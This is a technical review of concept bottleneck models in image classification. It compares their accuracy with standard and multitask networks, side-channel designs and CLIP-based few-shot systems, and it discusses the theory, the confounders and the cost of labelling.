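### Concept labels as privileged information

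Concept labels are an example of what learning theorists call privileged information, which is available in training but not at test time, such as a biopsy result that helps to train an image classifier. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, 2015) explains why such information might greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Error bounds typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for hard problems and $1/n$ for easy ones. If the extra information makes a hard problem easy, 1,000 examples could reduce the error as much as a million would without it. This would be a much larger gain than in the linear model, where both errors already shrink like $1/n$ and the concepts only reduce the constant.

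Such a gain occurs only under restrictive conditions. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023) studies a method that uses the extra information to decide which training examples to ignore. The method is guaranteed to improve accuracy only if the models that use the extra information are not much more flexible than the ordinary ones. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) assumes that the learner could not have recovered the information on its own, because it has too little data or the model cannot extract it. A network that would learn to detect bone spurs from the severity grades alone gains nothing from bone-spur labels.

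In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) reviewed the assumptions behind analyses of privileged information and concluded that theory gives little reason to expect it to help in general.

*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that earlier work had mixed together, namely how much extra information could reduce error and how much of that reduction a deployed model achieves. The potential reduction is the difference in error between a model that never has the information and one that has it even at test time. The reduction achieved depends on how well training transfers the information to a model that sees only the ordinary input.

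The true values of the 22 concepts in Marcou and colleagues' shortened bird list had a large potential to improve accuracy, but the hard bottleneck, which had to estimate those values from photographs, realised none of it.

Bokov and colleagues also propose a way to estimate, before training, how much the extra information could help. It compares how well randomly drawn models fit the training data with and without that information. The estimates tracked the actual gains in their tests, but the tests used simple statistical models and no concept bottlenecks.

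Related results come from the theory of step-by-step reasoning, where a model applies one rule repeatedly and the training data may or may not include the intermediate steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of steps when every step is labeled, but can grow in proportion to it when only the final answers are. For chains of yes-or-no steps, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that training on final answers alone needs at most about 40*M*/*e* times as many examples as training with every step labeled, where *M* is the number of steps and *e* is the permitted error.

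Intermediate labels can also be a distraction. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs problems where a single step is arbitrarily hard to learn but the answer after two steps is always the same, so predicting it requires no data. A bottleneck could similarly use scarce examples to learn a difficult concept that the task does not need. The comparison is loose, because a bottleneck model has only one intermediate stage and uses a different function on each side of it.

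### A Bayesian result that seems to disagree

Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, analysed linear networks that average over all plausible weights. For large samples, the expected error is about λ/*n*, where λ depends on the design. For a bottleneck with *N* inputs, *K* concepts and *M* outputs,

$$\lambda=\frac{(M+N)K}{2}$$

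The bottleneck's λ is half its number of weights. A standard network has a smaller λ for its size, because many combinations of its weights compute the same function. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and one output, the formulas give a λ of 5,005 for the bottleneck and 500 for a standard network with ten hidden units. Taken at face value, these values imply that the bottleneck has about ten times the error.

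However, the bottleneck's error covers its predictions of all ten concepts as well as the target, while the standard network's error covers only the target. Comparing the two errors therefore does not show which model predicts the target better, and it does not contradict Koh and colleagues.

A multitask network is a fairer comparison because it predicts the same eleven quantities. If the true relationship needs ten hidden units, the network's λ is also 5,005 with ten units and rises to 5,010 with twenty. In this example, it hardly matters whether the concepts are in the middle of the network or beside its output.

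In a follow-up, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, Hayashi and Sawada (2024) proved that a bottleneck with some unlabelled units has a lower error than one whose units all have concept labels. The same caution applies to this result, because the partly labelled model also has fewer concepts to predict, as they acknowledge. Its lower error need not mean a more accurate final answer.

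### Confounders

All of these results assume that test cases resemble training cases. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's other theorem concerns a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the image and the label in the training data. Suppose most dogs in the training photographs are outdoors and most cats indoors. A classifier can then separate them by their surroundings, and it will fail on a dog in a kitchen. In CLIP's space, each confounder is a direction $z_i$, just as each concept is a direction *c*. The theorem states that the bias in a linear classifier based on *c* satisfies

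$$\lVert \text{Bias}\rVert_2\;\propto\;\big\lVert\big(\langle c,z_1\rangle,\dots,\langle c,z_m\rangle\big)\big\rVert_2$$

where ⟨*c*, $z_i$⟩ measures the overlap between the two directions. The bias is zero only if the concept is perpendicular to every confounder. "Floppy ears" should overlap little with "outdoors", whereas "leash" probably overlaps more, so a designer should leave it out. The advice is practical, and Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar followed it in their experiments on MetaShift, a dataset of animals and objects in varying surroundings, by excluding concepts that describe the environment.

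In the underlying regression formula, bias depends on how strongly the concept and the confounder are correlated in the training data. The proof replaces this correlation with the geometric overlap between their directions, but the two may not match in practice. They agree if the data spread equally in all directions, which is not the case when there is a spurious correlation. If nearly every floppy-eared animal in the training set is outdoors, the scores for floppy ears and outdoor backgrounds are correlated even when their directions are perpendicular. Choosing concepts unrelated to the background still prevents the classifier from using the background directly, but it does not guarantee that the learned weights are correct.

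Errors in the concept scores cause a separate bias. If a score contains random error with as much variance as the true signal, regression halves its weight, and the weights on the other concepts shift to compensate. Unlike the concept noise of Koh and colleagues, annotators' mistakes do not affect the target, so they can bias a bottleneck in a way that the linear model leaves out.

### The invariance argument

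The more general argument for bottlenecks under distribution shift is that concepts keep their meaning when surroundings change. A crow's wings are black whether it is on a fence or a beach. If a model identifies crows by their wings and beaks, a new background should not matter.

Three assumptions make this precise. Let *P* be the training distribution and *Q* the test distribution. First, the concepts are complete in both. Second, the link between concepts and labels stays the same, so *Q*(*y* | *c*) = *P*(*y* | *c*). Third, the concept predictor makes the same mistakes at the same rates, so *Q*(ĉ | *c*) = *P*(ĉ | *c*). The bottleneck's error on the test data is then

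$$R_Q=\sum_c Q(c)\,r(c),\qquad r(c)=\sum_{y,\hat c}P(y\mid c)\,P(\hat c\mid c)\,L_Y\big(f(\hat c),y\big)$$

The expected loss *r*(*c*) for each combination of concepts is the same as in training, because neither of its factors has changed. Only the frequencies *Q*(*c*) can differ. If the shift affects only backgrounds, those frequencies also stay the same, so the error does too. A standard model has no such guarantee, because nothing in its training discourages it from using the background.

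Completeness is as hard to satisfy here as it was for small samples. The second assumption, that the link between concepts and labels is stable, is plausible for birds, whose species have fixed markings, but less so in medicine. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. A bottleneck model can use swelling to predict the grade, but this would cause errors at a clinic where many patients have swollen knees from sports injuries.

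The third assumption is the most doubtful, because the concept predictor is itself a neural network and can use the background too. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) considers concept predictors trained on one set of images and applied to another. It assumes that each concept's definition stays the same, but its bound on the predictor's error still adds a penalty to the training error for how different the two sets of images are. A network trained on birds photographed against fences may therefore fail to recognise a black wing on a beach, even though "black wing" means the same thing in both settings.

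Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar argue that human concepts are unlikely to be mixed up with spurious features, because people form them from a wide range of experience. That is a reason to trust the concepts themselves, but the network learns them from its training images, which may be much less varied.

Sharing concepts between classes offers some protection against relying on the background. If crows always sit on fences but other black-winged birds do not, a network can use the fence to identify crows, but it would miss most black wings that way. To find black wings on every species, it has to use the wings themselves. The protection weakens if every species has its own typical background, as in TravelingBirds, the test that Koh and colleagues built by pasting birds onto new scenes. The network could then learn which backgrounds go with black-winged species.

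Majority-vote labels make that shortcut easier, because a background that reveals the species also reveals all 112 concepts. Measuring concept accuracy on held-out photographs with the same backgrounds would not expose the problem, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote about skewed validation data. The shortcut is less reliable when each image is labeled individually, as the knee x-rays are, because the grade alone does not determine the labels.

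## Whether the extra labels or the bottleneck produces the gain

A third view is that the extra concept labels, not the bottleneck, make concept bottleneck models more accurate. For a fair comparison, the black-box network should therefore be trained on the same labels.

In the linear theory, by contrast, the concept labels help only if the model has a bottleneck. Training an ordinary linear regression to predict the concepts as well as the target doesn't change the target's weights, because the regression fits each output separately. In the favourable numerical example, a multitask regression would therefore have the same excess error as the standard model, 1.25, compared with 0.25 for the bottleneck. In a neural network, the outputs share earlier layers, so learning to predict bone spurs can change the features the network uses to predict the grade. Only experiments can show how much this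 sharing helps.

### Koh and colleagues' comparison

Koh and colleagues built their multitask model by adding to the standard network a penalty that encourages its last layer to be predictive of the concepts. They tried several weights for this penalty. The table gives the errors of all six models, with two standard deviations across training runs that differ only in their random starting points.

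| Model | Concept labels? | Answer must pass through the concepts? | Knee x-rays (typical error in grade) | Birds (percent wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no narrow layer | No | No | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 17.3 ± 0.3 |
| Standard | No | No | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| Multitask | Yes | No | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2 ± 0.2 |
| Joint bottleneck | Yes | Yes | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9 ± 0.6 |
| Sequential bottleneck | Yes | Yes | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3 ± 0.6 |
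| Independent bottleneck | Yes | Yes | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0 ± 1.2 |

On the knee x-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks have an error 0.023 lower than the standard model's. The multitask model, which has no bottleneck, achieves 0.016 of that reduction. The remaining 0.007 is smaller than the multitask model's margin of 0.010, so it could be chance. The independent bottleneck varies so much between runs that its results overlap with those of every other model.

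On the bird photographs, the gain comes from the extra labels, and the bottleneck reduces accuracy. The multitask model's error rate is 1.3 percentage points lower than the standard model's, which is about 75 fewer errors on the 5,794 test photographs. The joint bottleneck uses the same labels but misclassifies about 214 more photographs than the multitask model, and the sequential bottleneck misclassifies about 470 more.

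This loss appears when training ties the layer's 112 units to named concepts. The layer's narrowness does not explain it, because removing the layer from the standard model changes the error by just 0.2 points. Koh and colleagues also found that joint models with a lower weight on the concepts identified species more accurately but predicted the concepts less accurately.

The margins cover only differences between training runs. They do not show how much the results would change if the 1,295 test patients were replaced by others, so even the benefit of the labels on the knee x-rays is less certain than the table suggests. Koh and colleagues then dropped the multitask model because experts cannot correct its concepts. Their tests with smaller training sets and changed backgrounds therefore compare bottlenecks only with networks trained without concept labels.

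### Later comparisons

Koh and colleagues' multitask model beat a network trained without concept labels on both of their tasks. Some later work still treats such a network as the upper limit on accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, for example, calls its black box, trained only on class labels, a "gold standard" for class accuracy.

Laguna and colleagues made a multitask model by training a black box without concepts, then fine-tuning it on a small validation set to predict both concepts and task labels. They trained their joint bottleneck with concept labels for the whole training set. On chest x-rays from a Boston hospital, the black box scored 0.789, the multitask model 0.785 and the bottleneck 0.765, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The concept labels didn't help the multitask model there, and the bottleneck was less accurate than both other networks even though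 it had far more concept labels.

The order was different on synthetic data built to match a bottleneck's structure, where the bottleneck scored 0.713, the black box 0.686 and the multitask model 0.687. The linear theory predicts this pattern, but the scores varied by about 0.04 between simulations, and the bottleneck's extra labels could also explain its lead.

Another approach keeps the bottleneck and adds multitask training. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) introduced Coop-CBM, which also predicts the task label directly from the network's internal features during training. The final answer still goes through the concepts, but the extra prediction is supposed to help the concept layer learn what the task needs. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) retested the method on birds, animals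 and faces and found negligible differences in accuracy from an ordinary bottleneck model, even after more extensive tuning. If the bottleneck causes the loss of accuracy on birds, adding another training signal before it may not recover much.

### Adding a side channel

The 2025 experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of the labels. Their hybrid model places unlabelled units beside the concept units, and the final layer uses both. Their standard network has the same design, but the weight on the concept labels is set to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

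| Model | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 71.2 | 89.2 | 80.8 | 25.4 |
| Plain bottleneck | 71.0 | 87.5 | 77.0 | 24.2 |
| Hybrid model | 73.7 | 88.2 | 79.1 | 35.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7 | 91.1 | 80.1 | 34.9 |

Adding the labels raises accuracy by 2.5 points on birds and 10 points on faces, but lowers it by about one point on animals and 1.7 on everyday objects. The concept labels for everyday objects came from CLIP, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe them as noisy. The comparison is imperfect because the models for birds have different numbers of unlabelled units. The researchers also chose the standard network's settings for accuracy alone, but chose the concept models' settings partly for how well the models respond to corrections, which probably puts the hybrid at a slight disadvantage.

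The result on faces shows how concept labels can help without adding information about individual photographs. Each class is a combination of eight yes-or-no facial attributes, six of which are also the concepts, so the class label already determines all six concept labels. But a standard network treats the classes as unrelated categories, and it has fewer than 12,000 training photographs for more than 200 classes. The concept labels show which classes share an attribute, so the network can learn that attribute from all the classes that share it. The same applies to birds with majority-vote labels.

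The plain bottleneck also has these labels, but on faces it is no better than the standard network. Even if it predicts all six concepts perfectly, up to four classes remain possible, and it has no other units to represent the two missing attributes. The hybrid model benefits from the labels and can also learn those attributes through its unlabelled units.

### How concept embeddings work

The concept embedding model was the most accurate on birds and animals. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed it for cases where the concept list is incomplete. A plain bottleneck represents each concept by a single number. The embedding model computes two lists of numbers, or vectors, for each concept from the photograph. One vector, **u**, represents the concept as present, and the other, **v**, represents it as absent. A small scoring function uses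 both to estimate the probability *p* that the concept is present, and the model mixes the vectors in that proportion:

$$\text{mixture}=p\,\mathbf u+(1-p)\,\mathbf v$$

The model joins the mixed vectors for all concepts into one long list and passes it to a linear layer, which predicts the label. All parts train jointly.

For example, suppose the concept "black wing" has the vector (4, 1) when present and (0, −2) when absent, and the model estimates a 0.9 probability that it is present. The mixture is (3.6, 0.7). If an expert confirms that the wing is black, the probability becomes 1 and the vector becomes (4, 1). To prepare the model for such corrections, training replaces a random quarter of the estimated probabilities with the true concept values.

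The vectors depend on the photograph. Another black-winged bird might have the present vector (4, 3), and the final layer can use the difference between 1 and 3 to tell the species apart. The concept labels directly supervise only the probability, so the rest of the vector can carry anything that helps the task. For this reason, *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* classifies concept embedding models as side-channel models. They have concept supervision but no strict bottleneck.

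Their lead of 5.5 points over the standard network on birds is therefore evidence for the third view, but the labels may not account for all of it. The hybrid model uses the same concept labels and gains only 2.5 points. The embedding model passes 16 numbers for each of 112 concepts to its final layer, or 1,792 in total, while the standard network passes at most 312. The random corrections during training may also prevent overfitting. Training the same embedding model with the concept weight at zero would show how much the vectors contribute without the labels.

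A model can use a side channel heavily without needing it, because the side channel can also carry information available from the concepts. The 2025 side-channel paper measures how often a model's answer stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input. Models trained only for accuracy often changed their answers, even when adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts are sufficient. A penalty for relying on the side channel largely stopped this. When models predicted whether a face is young, the penalty shifted most of the final layer's weight from unlabelled units to named concepts, while accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent.

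### Opsahl and Antun's experiments

Most designers of side channels want to make an interpretable model more accurate. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, set interpretability aside and asked whether concept labels can reduce the number of images a network needs. Two of their designs add a skip connection, which carries features around the concept layer to the final prediction. One sums these features with the concept layer's output, and the other concatenates the two. A third design predicts the concepts gradually over several layers, then combines them with the last hidden layer.

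They tested these designs on CUB and on ConceptShapes, a synthetic dataset they created. Each ConceptShapes image contains two shapes, such as a triangle and a hexagon, and the task is to identify the pair. The concepts describe other features, such as whether the shapes are big, blue or striped and what the background looks like. Each class has a typical set of concepts. In the main experiments, each typical concept appears 98 percent of the time and each other concept 2 percent of the time, so the concepts are strong clues to the class but do not define it.

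Opsahl and Antun trained every model on subsets ranging from about 5 to 30 photographs per species on CUB and from 50 to 250 images per class on ConceptShapes. On both datasets, the models with a path around the concept layer were generally more accurate than the standard network and the plain bottleneck, especially with few images. Model size does not explain this on CUB, where the side-by-side model has about 252,000 trainable weights and the standard network about 249,000.

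ConceptShapes also lets researchers vary how informative the labels are. When every concept appears with probability 50 percent in every class, the labels contain no information about the class. In that setting, the models with side channels did no worse than the standard network. With five informative concepts instead of nine, their lead over the standard network narrowed a little. Both results suggest that the information in the labels matters, because the models should have kept their full lead if the architecture alone produced it.

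On CUB, however, the models barely learned the concepts. About half of the test photographs had 15 or more mistakes among the 112 concept predictions, which Opsahl and Antun consider about as good as random guessing. Most concepts are absent from any one bird, so a model that always answered "absent" would get most of them right. On ConceptShapes, by contrast, at most about one image in six had any mistakes.

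The gain on CUB is therefore hard to attribute to correct concept predictions. When Opsahl and Antun rounded each concept prediction to yes or no, the plain bottleneck became much less accurate, but the accuracy of the models with side channels hardly changed, so those models probably relied little on the exact concept values. The labels may instead have improved the layer that feeds both the concept predictions and the skip connection. Because the majority-vote labels act as a code for the species, learning to predict them is also roughly equivalent to training on the main task. A control with the same architecture and no concept penalty would show whether the labels helped at all, but Opsahl and Antun did not include one for CUB.

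Their set-up may also have made the concepts unusually hard to learn. They kept the weights of a pretrained image network fixed and trained only the layers after it. Koh and colleagues retrained their network on the bird photographs, and their sequential model got only 3.4 percent of concepts wrong, or about four per photograph. The high number of mistakes therefore reflects this set-up more than CUB bottlenecks in general.

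### The case for a strict bottleneck

Defenders of the bottleneck can accept that labels produce most of the accuracy gain and still prefer a strict bottleneck for its other benefits. An expert's corrections don't change a multitask model's answer, and Koh and colleagues point out that a side channel may retain an uncorrected estimate of the same concept. In a strict bottleneck, the model can use only the corrected value. Corrections to models with side channels can fail badly on unfamiliar images. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also describes side channels as raising accuracy but weakening both interpretability and correction.

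This argument applies only to strict bottlenecks, and many are not strict. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested datasets whose concept labels contained no information about the answer. A soft bottleneck was still highly accurate, but rounding its concept predictions reduced accuracy to near 0.5, as expected with uninformative labels. Opsahl and Antun found a related problem in their plain bottleneck for birds. Pixel changes that people would not notice altered the predicted species in 57 percent of the photographs it had classified correctly, without changing any yes-or-no concept prediction.

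According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), independent training with rounded concepts prevents leakage but reduces accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' results, the independent bottleneck misclassified 24.0 percent of the birds, compared with 19.9 percent for the joint one. A developer who wants corrections to work cleanly should therefore compare the independent bottleneck with the multitask model, which is almost eight points more accurate on birds.

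Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign, and that a model can use it to gain accuracy and still respond well to experts' corrections, provided training also minimises the task error when all concepts have their correct values. He adds that even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its answers if its concept list is incomplete. This weakens the case for preventing leakage where important concepts are missing, but not in a task like knee grading, where the concepts cover most of what radiologists look for.

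### What the same money would buy

Giving both models the same labels shows what the bottleneck contributes, but a developer also has to decide whether to buy the labels at all. The money could pay for more images with ordinary task labels. Suppose an image with its task label costs *a*, and labelling its concepts costs another *b*. If concept labels let a model reach the same accuracy with a fraction *q* of the images, they are worth buying when

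$$q(a+b)<a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{b}{a}<\frac{1-q}{q}$$

In the linear example with a noisy target, the bottleneck has a fifth of the standard model's excess error, so it needs about a fifth as many examples to reach the same error. Labeling an example's concepts is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about four times as much as a new example. With noisy concepts, the bottleneck needs about four fifths as many examples, so labeling is worthwhile only if it costs less than about a quarter as much as a new example.

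On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues' sequential bottleneck needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard model. At that ratio, scoring all ten concepts on an x-ray could cost up to about three times as much as obtaining and grading it before the bottleneck became the more expensive option. This estimate assumes that the whole saving comes from the bottleneck, but a multitask model might need equally few x-rays.

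Koh and colleagues expect adding concept labels, rather than collecting more examples, to be most attractive in medicine. A new training example may require an expensive or invasive procedure, while a doctor who is already examining an image can record a few more findings with little extra effort. Everyday photographs are usually cheap to obtain, and labelling many concepts in one can easily cost more than the photograph.

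The bird labels are an exception, because the models use only one set of concepts per species. Collecting an answer for each of the 28 attribute groups on all 11,788 photographs takes about 330,000 judgements. A birder who filled in the groups once per species would need only 5,600, and adding photographs would not raise that number. This approach doesn't work when each image needs its own labels, as the knee x-rays do.

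A developer may also need fewer concept labels than most experiments use. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) tested bottlenecks on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, and scored their task predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect. A plain bottleneck scored 0.99 with all the human concept labels and 0.94 with 0.71 percent of them, although its concept score fell from 0.99 to 0.77. Combining the same few labels with a model trained on images and text brought the task score back to 0.99. On CUB and CelebA, this combination predicted the task label better than a fully labelled bottleneck did.

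Some annotations do not improve accuracy. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) varied the share of training images with marks showing where each part of the object was. More marks helped the model locate the parts, but classification accuracy stayed essentially flat. Both studies vary how many annotations a bottleneck receives, but neither tests a standard network trained on the extra images that the money saved on annotations could buy. A developer with a fixed budget would need that comparison.

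## Experiments with small training sets

In theory, a concept bottleneck has its largest advantage over a standard network when training examples are scarce. Koh and colleagues tested this by training on fewer images while keeping the human concept labels. Most later experiments use no human concept labels. They use phrases from a language model as concepts and compare the bottleneck with a plain classifier trained on the same image features.

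### Fewer x-rays and fewer birds

Koh and colleagues retrained their models on random subsets of the data. For the knee task, they sampled uniformly at random from the full training set of 21,340 x-rays from 2,456 patients. For the bird task, they sampled within each species so that all 200 species kept similar numbers of photographs. They also shrank the validation sets, which they used to decide when to stop training.

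The experiments used the training settings that had worked best on the full data, because searching for new ones at every training set size would have taken a lot of computing. Small training sets often need stronger regularisation, such as a larger penalty on big weights. The reused settings may therefore have hurt one kind of model more than the other, and the experiments cannot show which.

With about a quarter of the x-rays (roughly 5,300), the sequential bottleneck was about as accurate as the standard model trained on all of them. When both were trained on the full data, the bottleneck's error was only 5 percent lower. The two results are consistent because, once extra data bring little improvement, reducing error even slightly takes thousands more examples.

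Extra x-rays may help little here because the same patients appear many times. The training set has almost nine x-rays per patient, taken of both knees over as many as five visits. A random quarter of the x-rays would still include at least one from about nine in ten patients, so most of the remaining x-rays show patients already in that quarter. A hospital with a quarter as many patients might not get the same benefit from a bottleneck.

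On the bird photographs, the joint bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than the standard model when training photographs were scarce, but less accurate when trained on the full set. The sequential and independent bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard model at every training set size.

Even the joint model's small lead may depend on photographs outside the subset. Koh and colleagues do not mention repeating the majority vote on concept labels for each subset. If they kept the original labels, a model trained on five photographs of crows used concept labels based on every crow photograph in the data.

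Neither experiment included a multitask model, so neither can separate the effect of the labels from that of the bottleneck.

### Why the knee x-rays favour a bottleneck

Because the severity grade depends on the same features that serve as concepts, a model that estimates those concepts well has little left to learn. The part that turns the concepts into a grade has only ten inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, so it needs relatively few examples. This step is harder in the bird task, because the final layer has to separate 200 species.

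The zeros used in place of missing concept scores may also have helped. Every patient who never reached grade 2, the usual threshold for arthritis, in either knee has zeros for eight of the ten concepts. Only the two scores for joint-space narrowing are available for every patient. If any of the other eight scores is above zero, the patient must have had arthritis in at least one knee at some point in the study.

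Suppose two patients without arthritis have the same faint bone spur in the right knee. One never develops arthritis, so the early x-ray is labeled as having no spur. The other reaches grade 2 in the left knee three years later, so a radiologist scores all of their x-rays, including the early one of the right knee, and may record the spur. The two early x-rays could look identical but have different labels, because the labels depend partly on what happened to the patient later.

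The concept labels therefore contain part of the answer. For a patient who never had arthritis, the eight zeros mostly repeat that the grade is the lowest. The zeros also make the concepts look more closely tied to the grade than they are, because no one recorded the minor spurs of patients without arthritis. This weakens the experiment as evidence that independent observations of bone spurs reduce the need for data. A hospital whose radiologists score every knee might get a different result.

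The measured accuracy is still valid. At test time the model gets only the x-ray, and it was not trained on any of the test patients, so it cannot get the answer from the zeros. The standard model also trains on the grades, so zeros that only repeat a grade give the bottleneck no extra information about that x-ray.

It is also unclear whether complete labels would have reduced the bottleneck's advantage. Some of the zeros wrongly mark real spurs as absent, which trains the network to overlook them and could have made the bottleneck less accurate. The problem is more serious when experts' concept values replace the model's predictions at test time, because the model then receives the affected labels directly.

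### Small and large sets of written concepts

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested bottleneck models on CIFAR-10 without human concept labels. The language model GPT-4 wrote 20 phrases for each of the ten classes, such as "floppy ears" for dogs and "landing gear" for airplanes. CLIP scored how well each image matched each phrase. An algorithm selected sets of 20, 30 or 50 phrases, and a linear regression predicted the class from the scores. The training sets ranged from 40 to 10,000 images.

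Models with small concept sets were more accurate when trained on few images, and models with larger sets were more accurate when trained on many, as the error formulas predict. The paper gives the thresholds as "n < 100" for small sets and "n > 200" for large ones. Its wording makes *n* the number of concepts, but GPT-4's lists contain only 200 phrases, and elsewhere in the paper *n* is the number of training images. It is probably the number of images here too, which would mean that small sets do better below about 100 images, or ten per class, and larger sets do better above about 200.

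The models may also have benefited from far more labelled data than they were trained on. The algorithm chose phrases by measuring prediction error on splits of the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 labelled images. If it used the whole set, even the model trained on 40 images relied on concepts selected using thousands of labels. A developer with only 40 labelled images could not select concepts this way.

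Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also compared their bottleneck with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features. They used bird photographs from CUB, images of 101 kinds of food and a collection of textures. On all three, the bottleneck was more accurate than the probe when there were fewer than about ten training images per class, but less accurate with larger training sets.

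### LaBo and the value of class names

In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had already run a similar comparison on 11 datasets, including birds, aircraft, skin lesions and satellite photographs. Their system, LaBo, uses GPT-3 to generate 500 sentences describing each class. A smaller language model splits these into short phrases, and LaBo deletes the class names. A selection algorithm then keeps 50 phrases per class, favouring varied phrases that match images of only a few classes.

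CLIP scores each image against every phrase, and a linear layer predicts the class from the scores. Each class starts with high weights on the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for it, rather than random weights, so the model has a rough description of a crow before it trains on any labelled images of crows.

*V2C-CBM* (2025) introduced a similar system that builds its concepts from common English words, such as "black head", instead of GPT-3's sentences. The paper reports results on ten of the same datasets, both with starting weights that link concepts to classes and with random starting weights. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. It compares each system with its own linear probe because the two studies average over slightly different datasets.

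| Labelled images per class | Probe in the LaBo study | LaBo | Probe in the V2C-CBM study | V2C-CBM, linked start | V2C-CBM, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7 | 63.4 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 50.4 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| 4 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 72.3 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 77.4 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| 16 | 81.5 | 79.1 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 79.7 |
| All | 87.4 | 85.7 | 87.0 | 85.2 | 85.7 |

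LaBo is 11.7 points more accurate than its probe with one image per class and 3 points more accurate with two, but it no longer leads with four. Its average lead across all six training sizes is 1.5 points, entirely because of its results with one and two images. V2C-CBM leads only with one image per class.

V2C-CBM is less accurate than the probe at every training set size when its starting weights are random. Both versions of V2C-CBM have the same concept layer, so its lead over the probe with one training image must come from the starting weights.

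This differs from the linear theory, in which a bottleneck helps by reducing the number of weights to estimate. For 200 bird species, LaBo's concept layer holds 10,000 scores, all computed from the 768 numbers that CLIP produces for an image. Increasing the number of phrases per class from one to 50 raised LaBo's accuracy with a single training image from 41.9 to 63.0 percent. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found that small concept sets work better when there are few training images, but their regression had to learn every weight from the training data. LaBo's extra phrases probably do less harm because their weights start at sensible values.

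The starting weights contain knowledge that the linear probe lacks, because GPT-3 wrote its descriptions from the class names, whereas the probe treats the classes as unnamed categories. V2C-CBM measured how much the names matter on a set of flower photographs. With one image per class, its system was 88.4 percent accurate when it used the class names to find concepts, and 77.2 percent when it used the training images instead.

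A black box can use class names too. In zero-shot classification, CLIP needs no labelled examples. It compares each image with phrases such as "a photo of a crow" and chooses the closest match. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports that this method averages 69.7 percent accuracy on LaBo's 11 datasets. LaBo is less accurate than that with one or two labelled images per class, and overtakes it only with four.

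The comparison is approximate because zero-shot results vary between studies. On CIFAR-100, Gong and colleagues report 78.3 percent accuracy, while *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (2025) reports 55.6 percent for the same CLIP design. Using the second paper's figures for the eight datasets the studies share would lower the average zero-shot accuracy to about 66 percent. That is still higher than LaBo's accuracy with one image, but not higher than its accuracy with two.

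CLIP identifies birds much less accurately from written descriptions than from species names. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* tested several sets of descriptions that leave out the species name. The best set reached 25.0 percent accuracy, compared with 63.4 percent for the names alone.

Yang and colleagues tested CompDL, an earlier bottleneck that uses CLIP to score human-designed descriptions, and found it less accurate than both LaBo and the linear probe. With one photograph per bird species, CompDL was 13.6 percent accurate, the linear probe 28.4 percent and LaBo 35.1 percent. With five photographs per species, LaBo and the probe were almost tied, at 55.7 and 55.4 percent, while CompDL reached 33.2 percent.

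### Later systems and their missing rivals

Gong and colleagues introduced a bottleneck that starts from CLIP's zero-shot classifier and has almost exactly the same accuracy before any training. With 1 to 16 labelled images per class, it is on average 5 points more accurate than LaBo. Adding those 5 points to LaBo's published results would put the new bottleneck about 7 points above the linear probe on average.

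The paper's main few-shot experiment compares its bottleneck only with LaBo, not with a black box. Comparing the bottleneck with a linear probe that also started from the zero-shot classifier would show whether the concepts contribute anything beyond the class names. With all the training data, the bottleneck is 87.0 percent accurate, slightly below the ordinary linear probe's 87.4 percent.

*Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* compares its bottleneck with a probe, using 16 images per class and half of each dataset's classes. The probe was far more accurate on aircraft, at 50.9 percent against 38.7, and also on flowers and everyday objects. The bottleneck was more accurate on birds, at 91.9 percent against 86.4.

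The bottleneck's lead usually disappears after a few training images, but it lasts on the bird dataset. The concepts may not explain all of that lead, because the bottleneck, unlike the probe, also trains extra inputs to CLIP's image network. These inputs raised the bottleneck's accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across the nine datasets.

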